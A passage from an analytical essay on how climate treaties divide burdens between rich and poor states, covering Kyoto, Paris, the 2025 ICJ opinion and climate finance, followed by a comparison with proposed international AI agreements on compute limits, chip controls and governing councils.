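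Article 4(3) also requires Annex II states to provide "new and additional" money to cover the full cost of developing countries' reports and the full incremental cost of their other agreed measures. Incremental cost is the extra cost of the cleaner option. If a wind farm costs $120 million and the coal plant it replaces would have cost $100 million, the incremental cost is $20 million. Article 4(4) requires the same states to help particularly vulnerable developing countries pay for adapting to climate change, but neither paragraph sets a total amount.

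The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) gave 37 states and the European Union binding individual emission targets, which together were meant to bring their emissions at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Each target was a duty of result with a figure and a date, both of which Article VI of the NPT lacks. Developing countries had no targets, because the parties had agreed in 1995 to exempt them from new commitments.

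This design ended with Kyoto's second round of targets, which covered fewer states and ran until 2020. The parties never agreed on a third round. Under the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2015), every party, rich or poor, sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. The agreement still refers to "developed" and "developing" countries, but it doesn't define these terms or list the states in each group.

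The Paris Agreement still differentiates between developed and developing countries in the wording of their duties. Article 2(2) says that parties will implement the agreement to reflect common but differentiated responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances". Under Article 4(4), developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with economy-wide absolute targets, which limit a country's total emissions however fast its economy grows. The article only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Article 9(1) uses firmer language, saying that developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to help developing ones cut emissions and adapt. The final draft of Article 4(4) also said "shall", but negotiators changed it to "should" in the last hours because the United States would not accept a binding duty there.

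### Three reasons to ask more

Under this principle rich states usually carry more, but Stone (2004) points out in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* that differentiation doesn't always favour the poor. He counts the NPT as an example, along with the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of large warships each and Japan 315,000. We therefore learn little about a treaty's fairness from whether it differentiates, because fairness depends on the reason for the difference.

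Climate law has at least three such reasons, and governments disagree about how to combine them. Rajamani's *Differentiation in the Emerging Climate Regime* finds that states agree that their responsibilities differ, but there is little agreement on the formula.

The first ground in the convention's preamble is past contribution, the idea that whoever caused a problem should do most to fix it. The preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of historical and current emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, later estimated that they produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent.

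States can at best partly excuse their past emissions by arguing that earlier generations didn't know the harm they were doing and that people alive today didn't choose their ancestors' power stations. About 42 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions since industrialisation came between 1990 and 2019, after the IPCC's first report had warned governments. But China's emissions grew enormously in those decades, so counting only the emissions that states knew to be harmful shifts some of the responsibility away from Europe and the United States.

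Present capacity is a different reason to ask more of a state. A rich state can replace its power stations without leaving anyone hungry, whatever it emitted in the past. Capacity is also easier to measure and update than blame. But assigning duties by capacity can place a heavy burden on a state that did little harm, only because it became rich.

The third ground, the development needs of others, is a reason to ask less of poor states, which leaves more for other states to do. The preamble states that developing countries' share of emissions will grow as they meet their social needs. European law once applied similar reasoning in setting national emission limits. Stone cites a directive on large combustion plants that required Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 70 per cent from 1980 levels by 2003, while Portugal could increase its emissions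 by 79 per cent.

In 1992 the three grounds mostly identified the same countries. They now overlap much less, as some rough comparisons show.

| State | Past emissions | Present capacity | Unmet development needs | Annexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Largest of any state | High | Low | I and II |
| Russia | Large | Middling | Moderate | I |
| Singapore | Small | High | Low | Neither |
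| China | Large, mostly since 1990 | High and rising | Moderate | Neither |
| India | Moderate in total, small per person | Moderate | Great | Neither |
| Malawi | Tiny | Very low | Great | Neither |

The annexes treat Singapore and Malawi alike, which only one of the three grounds, past emissions, would justify. The annexes were already a poor fit under the Kyoto Protocol. Stone notes that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had no targets, while comparatively poor Greece and Portugal did.

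### What Article 4(7) makes conditional

Under Article 4(7) of the convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their own commitments on finance and technology. The article also describes development and ending poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

In climate law, the weaker parties have a written acknowledgement that how far they meet their commitments depends on what the stronger parties deliver. The non-nuclear-weapon states never got such a clause, although Sweden sought one.

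But the clause makes much less conditional than it first appears to.

- It concerns the extent to which developing countries implement their commitments. It doesn't say that the commitments lapse, or that a state may suspend them.
- Only failures on finance and technology count. If Canada pays its share but misses its emission target, Article 4(7) gives Kenya no excuse.
- Developed countries' duties aren't conditional in return. They can't stop paying because a developing country has done too little.
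- The clause covers commitments "under the Convention". The duty to submit a national target comes from the Paris Agreement, which says more mildly that greater support will allow developing countries to aim higher.

"Will depend" can also be read in two ways: as a prediction, since a government without money for solar plants won't build them, or as a legal condition. Stone writes only that the article "suggests" such a link. Nobody has the job of deciding when developed countries have failed to meet their commitments, and without an agreed sum it would be hard to decide.

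Developing countries also have little to withhold under Article 4(7). Stone calls their common responsibilities under the climate treaties nominal, mainly reporting. The clause has probably mattered more in negotiations over new duties, where a developing country can cite it as a reason to ask for money first. Many have since put the condition into their Paris pledges, offering one target they will meet alone and a higher one that depends on foreign support. The question of whether the money arrived has caused much of the dispute over climate law's fairness.

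### The World Court's opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The court's advisory opinion, issued on 23 July 2025, is not binding, but it is the court's fullest account of how climate obligations differ between states.

The court held that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities creates no new obligations by itself, but guides the interpretation of existing ones in treaties and unwritten customary law. Its application to custom is important because, as Stone noted in 2004, industrialised countries had expressly denied accepting the principle as customary law. The court didn't declare it to be custom either, but reached a similar result by using it to interpret existing customary obligations.

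Customary international law obliges every state to guard against significant environmental damage with "all the means at its disposal", and the court applied this to the climate. A state with more means therefore has to do more. This is a duty of conduct. A poor state must also do what it can, but the court accepted that failing to act for lack of resources may not be a breach. On this reasoning, a rich country that left every climate treaty would still have to do more than a poor one.

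The court also gave the old lists less weight than many developing countries do. It said that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static", and that this distinction alone can't determine the difference in what states owe. The standard rises as a state grows richer. The court described a spectrum from the richest long-term emitters to the least developed countries. In between are states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and can afford to act. The court named none of them, but China fits the description.

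The court rejected the argument that governments may put whatever they like in their national targets. Each target must reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and the standard for judging it varies with the state's past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. The court also confirmed that developed countries have a binding duty to pay. The Paris Agreement sets no amount, but the court said that the level must allow states to achieve the agreement's goals, and that it can be assessed by what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need.

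Developing countries didn't get everything they might have wanted. The court declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution pays for it, because the climate treaties don't include it and states haven't accepted it as a general rule between themselves. A state's past emissions therefore don't automatically make it owe compensation, though they do raise the standard it has to meet. It might still owe compensation if it broke a duty.

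The opinion uses all three grounds but doesn't weight them. Negotiators need to know how much more Germany, for example, should do than South Korea, and the opinion doesn't provide the formula that Rajamani found missing.

### A privilege inside the burden

Kyoto placed the burden on rich states, but it measured that burden from what each state already emitted. For the first five-year period, the rule was:

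allowance = 5 × target percentage × emissions in the base year

The base year was normally 1990, though some formerly communist countries could choose a more favourable one. A state that had polluted more in its base year received a larger allowance, a practice known as grandfathering.

The United States had a Kyoto target of 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions. It emitted 4.96 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, according to the emissions table that accompanied the protocol, and the 1990 census counted 249 million people. India emitted roughly 0.6 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement, and had about 870 million people. Kyoto also covered other gases, but carbon dioxide is enough to show the effect.

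| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide per person, 1990 | 19.9 tonnes | about 0.7 tonnes |
| Kyoto target | 7 per cent below 1990 | None |
| Yearly allowance per person (1990 population) | 18.5 tonnes | No limit |

After its cut, the United States would have been allowed to emit more than twenty times as much carbon dioxide per person as India had. Population growth narrows the gap: divided among the 309 million Americans of 2010, the same allowance is about 15 tonnes each, roughly ten times what Indians emitted per person that year. The United States didn't ratify the protocol, so its allowance never took effect, but the same formula applied to Japan and Germany, which did ratify it.

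Kyoto gave Americans no right to pollute that it denied to Indians. India had no cap, so it could legally have emitted 20 tonnes per person, or 50. The gap between the two countries was in how much they emitted and could afford to emit. In Hohfeld's terms, India kept its whole liberty to emit, while the protocol would have taken away part of the United States' liberty. The NPT, by contrast, would have required India to give up the bomb while letting the United States keep it.

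The baseline becomes a privilege for rich states once poor states accept caps on the same formula. If India had agreed to freeze its emissions at the 1990 level, it would have locked in 0.7 tonnes per person, while the United States kept 18.5. Stone observes of an earlier treaty on sulphur that the same percentage cut can demand very different quantities and efforts. Developing countries therefore had good reason to be wary of joining later on terms designed for states that were already rich.

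Grandfathered allowances were also worth money, because states could sell the ones they didn't need. Russia's target was its 1990 emissions level. By the late 1990s its emissions had fallen by about a third, mostly because its economy had collapsed, so it held a large surplus of allowances without making any climate effort.

There was a practical case for the baseline, since power stations last for decades and governments had reasonably good figures for 1990. An equal allowance per person, set at that year's world average of a little over 4 tonnes, would have required the United States to cut its emissions by nearly four fifths. It's hard to imagine the Senate agreeing to that when it wouldn't accept 7 per cent. The baseline made agreement easier, but that doesn't make a heavy polluter's larger share fair.

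### The five questions applied to climate law

1. Developed states lose the most freedom compared with having no treaty. Under Kyoto only they and the formerly communist states had caps. Under Paris every state must set a target and make a serious effort to meet it, but the standard is higher for states that can do more.
2. Capable states keep no legal permission that others lack. Kyoto's baseline let them keep a larger share of actual emissions, which would have become a legal advantage if poorer states had accepted caps on the same terms.
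3. Developed states pay, and Annex I states have had to report in more detail and more often than the rest. This is the reverse of the NPT, under which the five nuclear-weapon states have the lightest inspections.
4. No group has a permanent veto over amendments to the convention. If consensus fails, three quarters of the parties voting can adopt one, though it binds only those that accept it. Large emitters did have extra power over Kyoto's start, because it needed ratification by Annex I states with 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Once the United States had refused, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia.
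5. A state can change category, but only if it agrees. Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I, and Turkey left Annex II in 2002. Nobody can move Singapore or Saudi Arabia onto either list against its will. The Paris Agreement has no lists, and on the court's reading a state's duties grow with its means even if it still calls itself developing. None of the three treaties sets a date for the difference to end.

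## What have unequal burdens cost climate law?

Complaints about the NPT come mostly from the states it restricts, while both rich and poorer states complain about climate law. Rich states object that they have duties their competitors don't, and poorer states object that the rich haven't paid what they promised. The rich states' complaint is probably more dangerous for the treaties, because when a large emitter leaves a treaty, the treaty loses that state's emission cuts and money.

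### The Senate's two conditions

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. According to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), the resolution was non-binding and had 65 sponsors. But ratifying a treaty takes two thirds of the Senate, so the vote showed President Bill Clinton what terms he would need to negotiate.

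In *S. Res. 98* (1997), the U.S. Senate resolved that the United States should not sign an agreement with new emission limits for the Annex I states unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators feared lost jobs, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs, which they attributed partly to "the disparity of treatment" between the two groups.

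The condition required developing countries only to "limit or reduce" their emissions, a milder demand than equal treatment. A cap that let India's emissions keep rising to a stated level would have met it. The senators objected to the complete exemption, which they called "environmentally flawed". Kyoto contained that exemption, so it failed their test regardless of its cost.

The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush told four senators in a letter that he opposed it because it exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. He said the 95–0 vote showed a consensus that Kyoto was "unfair and ineffective". In the same letter he dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations, citing high energy prices and shortages in California.

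### Canada leaves once, the United States twice

Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 with a target of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions. By 2010 its emissions were roughly a sixth above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said that a protocol covering neither the United States nor China could not work, and that meeting the target would cost Canadians about 14 billion dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the other parties could judge whether Canada had kept its promise.

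The Paris Agreement removed most of what the senators had objected to, since every party has a target and chooses its own. The United States joined in 2016. In June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that it would leave, calling the agreement "very unfair" to his country and objecting that China could raise its emissions for another thirteen years. The complaint was odd because the United States had picked its own target, and many lawyers thought it could have lowered that target without leaving.

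The exit took effect in November 2020, and President Joe Biden reversed it three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In the order, he objected that such agreements sent American money to countries that "do not require, or merit, financial assistance".

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the framework convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Until then it remains a party to the convention, with the reporting and finance duties of an Annex II state. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives travelled to the November 2026 climate conference to press for renewed cooperation.

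*U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) describes a UN report from October 2026 that projects 2.6°C of warming this century if the remaining countries keep their pledges. That is 0.3°C higher than the comparable estimate a year earlier, and the report attributes part of the increase to the United States abandoning its pledge.

So far the American exit hasn't led many other countries to leave. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted new national targets, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for that month's conference. Submitting a target is easy, though, and some governments may have aimed lower than they would have if the United States had stayed.

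### How a fixed list loses support

China is on neither of the convention's lists, which was easy to defend when governments drew them up. The shares below are rounded figures from the Global Carbon Project, a research network, and cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry.

| | 1992 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Today's 27 EU members | 16 per cent | 6 per cent |
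| China | 12 per cent | 32 per cent |
| India | 3 per cent | 8 per cent |

In 1992 rich states could accept China's exemption without losing much. As China grew, the states with duties produced a shrinking share of world emissions, so their cuts did less to solve the problem, and their factories competed with more exempt ones. Kyoto's second round of targets covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions. The exempt states had no reason to volunteer for duties.

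In 1997 the senators warned that developing countries' emissions would pass those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015. They did so several years earlier. The senators' resolution also named Mexico and South Korea, which had no prospect of an emissions target even though both had by then joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

China can reply that its emissions per person are still well below America's and that the United States has emitted far more since industrialisation. Both points are true, and they justify asking less of China than of the United States, but not exempting it entirely, as the Kyoto list did. The NPT's cutoff date causes the opposite problem by keeping India, which became capable after 1967, out of the privileged group. China became capable after 1992, and nobody could move it into climate law's burdened group.

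Paying for other countries' climate action raises the same difficulty. In *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the "Usual Suspects"*, Higgins (2026) tracks $102 billion from providers that the convention doesn't traditionally treat as contributors. These states evidently can pay, but the convention's old list of contributors gives them no duty to do so, and the donors on that list have noticed that.

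There is some evidence that dropping the lists helped. In September 2025 China announced that by 2035 it would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak. Critics called the figure weak, but it was China's first target for an absolute cut across its whole economy, and China chose it under an agreement that lets countries set their own targets.

### The hundred billion dollars

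At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Because the promise was to "mobilise" the money, they can count grants, loans and private investment that their public money attracted. The OECD keeps the official tally.

| Year | Total, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 115.9 |
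| 2023 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 136.7 |

The rich states therefore met their promise two years late. The figures from 2022 onwards are in the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion, or 7 per cent, of the 2024 total, and the OECD reports that this was less than in 2022.

Even the late success depends on what one counts. In *The Climate Finance Files*, an analysis for the anti-poverty campaign ONE, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) tried to match each commitment recorded for 2024 with a payment. They set aside $35.1 billion of export credits and private finance, for which no payment records exist. That left $101.6 billion of public money, of which they could trace $60.4 billion as paid.

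Broken promises explain at most part of the missing $41 billion. Projects take years, so payments lag behind commitments when commitments are growing. Rivera and colleagues attribute $13 to $16 billion of the gap to this lag. Another $11.9 billion appears in the OECD's total but not in the providers' own project records. Still, a government such as Malawi's has some reason to ask where the reported record of $136.7 billion went.

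In 2024 the parties agreed on a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. India's delegate called the decision an "optical illusion". Finance would have to grow by a little over 7 per cent a year from its 2024 total to reach the goal, although the new goal draws on a wider range of sources, which makes it easier to reach. The parties also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all public and private sources, which *Five Things to Watch on Climate Finance at COP31* (Thwaites, 2026) describes as a long way off.

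Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that developed countries' current public pledges amount to $11.7 billion a year, down from about $40 billion. Most of the old pledges ran out in 2025, and only five countries had announced new multi-year ones. Britain was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan may still pledge, so the final fall could be smaller, but nobody expects a pledge from the United States.

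### What the conferences of 2025 and 2026 did

The 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, called for tripling adaptation finance, which pays for things like sea walls and drought-resistant crops. But the parties set the deadline at 2035, five years later than poorer states had wanted, and didn't promise that the money would be in addition to the $300 billion, according to Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge*. Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30's final plenary* adds that they didn't specify the starting amount. Adaptation finance was almost $33 billion in 2022. Tripling that would cover about a third of the $310 billion a year that the UN's environment agency estimates developing countries need.

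Developing countries also wanted talks devoted to Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, which obliges developed countries to provide money, but they got a two-year programme on climate finance in general. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the main developing-country bloc, the G77 and China, argued that the programme should put this legal obligation into effect and not just set up another process (Raman 2026, *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*). Raman writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries.

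The bloc secured talks through 2027 and 2028. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, another of the network's reports, considers this a big win because developed countries had resisted even having the item on the agenda. The win is modest, since the decision provides for workshops and annual reports but no money. Developing countries also asked for a baseline and a path for tripling adaptation finance. Hong (2026) reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re: global goal on adaptation* that developed countries proposed having no text on the subject. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that a proposed target of $120 billion for adaptation was left undecided.

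The Antalya conference failed to adopt its main political text because the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours for lacking a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, also for the Third World Network, write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. So the poorer states' grievance over money didn't block the decision. Its effect is clearer in the years that negotiators now spend arguing over a promise made in 2009.

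### Do fairer terms win more support?

Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested this on the public in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). They showed about 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary climate agreements and asked which they preferred. The agreements varied at random in features such as the monthly cost to a household, how countries divided the total cost, whether 20, 80 or 160 countries took part, and what happened to a country that missed its target. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

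Cost to the household mattered a great deal. People also preferred agreements with more members. Agreements in which only rich countries paid were less popular than those that divided costs by emissions or asked rich countries to pay more than poor ones. Responses were similar in all four countries. This fits the Senate's complaint rather well, since these voters accepted a heavier share for rich countries but disliked exempting everyone else. They may have disliked the exemption because it seemed unfair or because an agreement without China seemed useless, and the experiment can't fully separate these reasons.

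Other surveys qualify these findings. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little support in the United States and 25 other countries for cutting fossil fuel use only if others did the same. In *A fair share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese to choose among burden-sharing rules. People in both countries tended to favour rules that cost their own country less, which suggests that their views of fairness depend partly on who pays.

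A laboratory game avoids some of these problems because the players can lose real money. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Each group had to pay a total of €120 into a common account over ten rounds or face a 50 per cent chance of losing whatever its members had left. In some groups, the researchers created rich and poor players by making half the members pay in the first three rounds while the other half paid nothing.

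Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of the ten unequal ones did. When players could announce in advance what they meant to pay, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players usually made up for their initial advantage by paying more later, and signalled early that they would. The experiment had only ten groups per version, and students with €40 each are a poor proxy for governments. Still, the result suggests that inherited inequality makes cooperation harder and that an early, visible offer from the rich can offset much of the harm.

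The most encouraging recent work is *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), by Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch. They asked 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a worldwide carbon price whose revenue would be split equally among everyone on earth. Although respondents were told that the average person in their country would lose money, about three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it. The researchers also asked respondents how many policies on a list they supported, without asking which ones, and found little sign that people had feigned support to look generous.

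If just over half of Americans would support a scheme that costs them money to benefit poorer countries, public resentment of unequal burdens can't be the whole reason their government keeps leaving climate agreements.

### Unfairness or domestic politics?

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. On this view, governments rarely wait to see what other countries do, and complaints about unfair treaties are mostly a respectable way to defend domestic industries.

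The timing suggests that countries' decisions to join or leave climate treaties depended more on domestic politics than on the treaties' terms. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto for a decade, then ratified it in December 2007, days after a new government took office. Canada ratified Kyoto under the Liberals and withdrew under the Conservatives. The United States joined Paris, left, rejoined and left again within ten years. In each case, the party in power had changed but the treaty's terms had not. The American complaint also persisted after the terms improved. Paris abolished the lists that had divided countries by obligation, but Trump still left it on the ground that it was unfair to the United States.

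But domestic interests explain the 95–0 vote less well. Senators who wanted action on climate change voted with those who didn't, and many came from states with little coal. Japan's refusal of a second target in 2010 is harder still to explain that way. Japan had hosted the Kyoto conference, and it met its first target, partly by buying credits. It refused the second because the protocol left out the largest emitters, but it remained a party. A government that objects to others' exemptions is more credible when it has done its own share than when it is about to miss its target, as Canada was.

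The two explanations probably work together. Domestic politics determines whether a government wants to leave, and an exemption for a large competitor gives those who want to leave an argument that is hard to answer. Even without the exemption, Kyoto might have failed in the Senate over the condition about economic harm. Japan's refusal is therefore clearer evidence than any of the American exits that unequal burdens damaged the legitimacy of climate law.

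### Who can damage each treaty

| | NPT | Climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Who is aggrieved | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Rich states, over exempt competitors; poorer states, over money |
| What they can do | Refuse stricter inspections, withhold agreement at conferences, join the nuclear ban | Rich states can leave, aim lower or stop paying; poorer states can make their targets conditional and block joint decisions |
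| What the treaty loses | Mostly new duties and agreed texts | Emission cuts and finance |

France has little reason to leave the NPT, because the treaty lets it keep its weapons and imposes few obligations it would want to escape. Most non-nuclear-weapon states also stay in because they fear their neighbours, so resentment can build for decades while few states leave.

A rich state that leaves a climate treaty saves money at once and loses very little. It still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty for leaving. Poorer states have the weakest position. If Malawi left in protest at unpaid climate finance, it would lose its claim to the money, and the effect on world emissions would be too small to measure.

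The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with states that stayed out. The European Union has begun doing something similar by charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement. But the charge applies to goods from India as well as from the United States, and Chatterjee and Kung list it among the developing countries' complaints at Antalya. A measure that makes shirking more expensive for rich states can also shift some of the burden onto poorer ones, which the 1992 lists were meant to prevent.

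## Which pattern do proposed AI agreements follow?

No treaty yet restricts the development of frontier AI, so only proposals can be compared with the NPT and climate law. Researchers have published several since 2023, some with numbered articles and inspection rules. Most openly borrow from the NPT, but not the same parts of it.

A treaty can favour capable states in what it lets them do and in how much control it gives them over its terms. The NPT does both. It lets the five nuclear-weapon states hold weapons that others may not, and it lets each of them veto any amendment. An AI treaty could do one without the other. For example, the United States and China might accept the same limit on training as Ireland but still be the only governments that decide what the limit is.

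### One limit and two vetoes

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group. MIRI fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

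The limits on training are the same for every party. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a fortieth of what Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The otherwise uniform rule therefore slightly favors companies that already have frontier models, because they would keep them.

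Each party would also have 120 days to place every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a laboratory would struggle to break the ban with one small undeclared cluster.

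States that stay out would remain legally free to train any AI they like. But the parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would control sales of other advanced chips, including most phone processors. If a state outside the agreement still worked towards superintelligence, the parties could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project. A country that stayed out would probably lose far more than India did by staying outside the NPT.

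So far this agreement resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention in applying one prohibition to everyone. But states would not have equal power over how it is run. An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical staff. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and act only by consensus. Each could also veto the technical staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that other strong states may negotiate for seats.

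These powers would extend to laboratories in other countries. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would have to disclose its code and data, then get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. Brazil would have no power to block an American training run.

The council would also have to approve sales of chip-making equipment between parties, and it could limit how many AI chips the parties made each year. The two members' privilege in control therefore starts to produce a privilege in substance, because a state that obeyed every rule might never get a chip factory if one of them distrusted it.

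The United States and China could also block inspections on their own soil. A party that suspects a secret data centre may request a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus, so either country could veto it. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. The United States and China would still monitor each other through their intelligence agencies, but most other parties have much weaker services and would depend on what the council allowed.

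Scher and colleagues defend the council because it reflects geopolitical reality. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so an agreement needs both countries. They add that rules are easier to adapt when few states have to approve a change.

The first argument explains why both countries must join, but it doesn't show that each needs a veto over a Brazilian training run. The second is weaker, since two rivals that must agree can easily deadlock. The technical head could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft does put the financial burden on the powerful, because only council members would fund the regular budget.

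MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book on the same danger in 2025. The book's website carries a companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It sets the same training limits, but its council has fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten. The council decides by vote, mostly by simple majority, and no member has a veto. All parties contribute to the budget, and each has one vote in an annual conference that sets overall policy.

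The five reserved seats are still a privilege, but the choice of states is odd because the UN Charter named them in 1945 for reasons unrelated to AI. A reserved seat is also worth much less without a veto. It is doubtful that the United States and China would join on such terms.

### Chips for states that qualify

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting the supply of chips, with no upper limit on training. An International AI Agency would develop safety and security standards and check whether states apply them. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant.

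This copies Article III of the NPT, on safeguards and exports, but leaves out the division between states that may have the weapon and states that may not. The suppliers would also have to meet the standards. Their companies would notify the government before the largest training runs, and might later need its permission. A state that failed the test could regain access by complying, so the favoured category is open, as under the Montreal Protocol.

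Control is much less equal. Belfield points out that the agreement needs the active participation of only a few suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They have strong leverage over buyers because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them as it might uranium. Some of that control could be built into the hardware. Belfield describes a chip that would join a large training run only after several parties had approved the work cryptographically. He compares this to distributing a veto, so the balance of control would depend on who held the keys.

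Belfield concedes that critics may accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating an "unfair divide", and he cites Egeland's thesis on nuclear hierarchy. He expects complaints from large chip importers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies to the charge that the agreement is hostile to China by arguing that American export controls already cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way back.

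That reply is fair for China, because without the agreement it would still face the existing controls. It doesn't apply to a country that can buy chips freely now but would need a certificate under the agreement. China's route to regaining access to chips is also uncertain. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, so China would have to satisfy inspectors from a body it didn't belong to.

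He also proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western companies train frontier models together in a joint project, which would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. He considers this more legitimate than a purely private or purely American project, which is plausible, but he compares no other alternatives. Kenya's government might rank all three low. The joint project would make the scheme a privilege in substance too, since a certified state outside the alliance could buy chips but would have no place in the main frontier programme.

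### A ban with or without an exception

An earlier draft was stricter about existing models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil, also set the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it would have banned possessing and using larger models as well as developing them. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about twenty times that much compute. The United States would have had to switch off its best systems, while most countries would have given up nothing they had. The Chemical Weapons Convention put the same kind of burden on states with stockpiles, which had to destroy them.

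Article IX of the draft closely follows Article VI of the NPT. Each party "undertakes to pursue in good faith negotiations" on ending an AI arms race and preventing another. In the NPT, that promise had to compensate other states for the weapons the five nuclear-weapon states kept. The draft adds the promise to a ban that already binds the strongest states, so its weakness would matter less.

The draft leaves control mostly unsettled. The parties would review the limit at a yearly conference in Geneva, but a future agency would adjust it and could lift it once the agency knew how to build human-level AI safely. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency, and Miotti doesn't specify who would govern it. States would also report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

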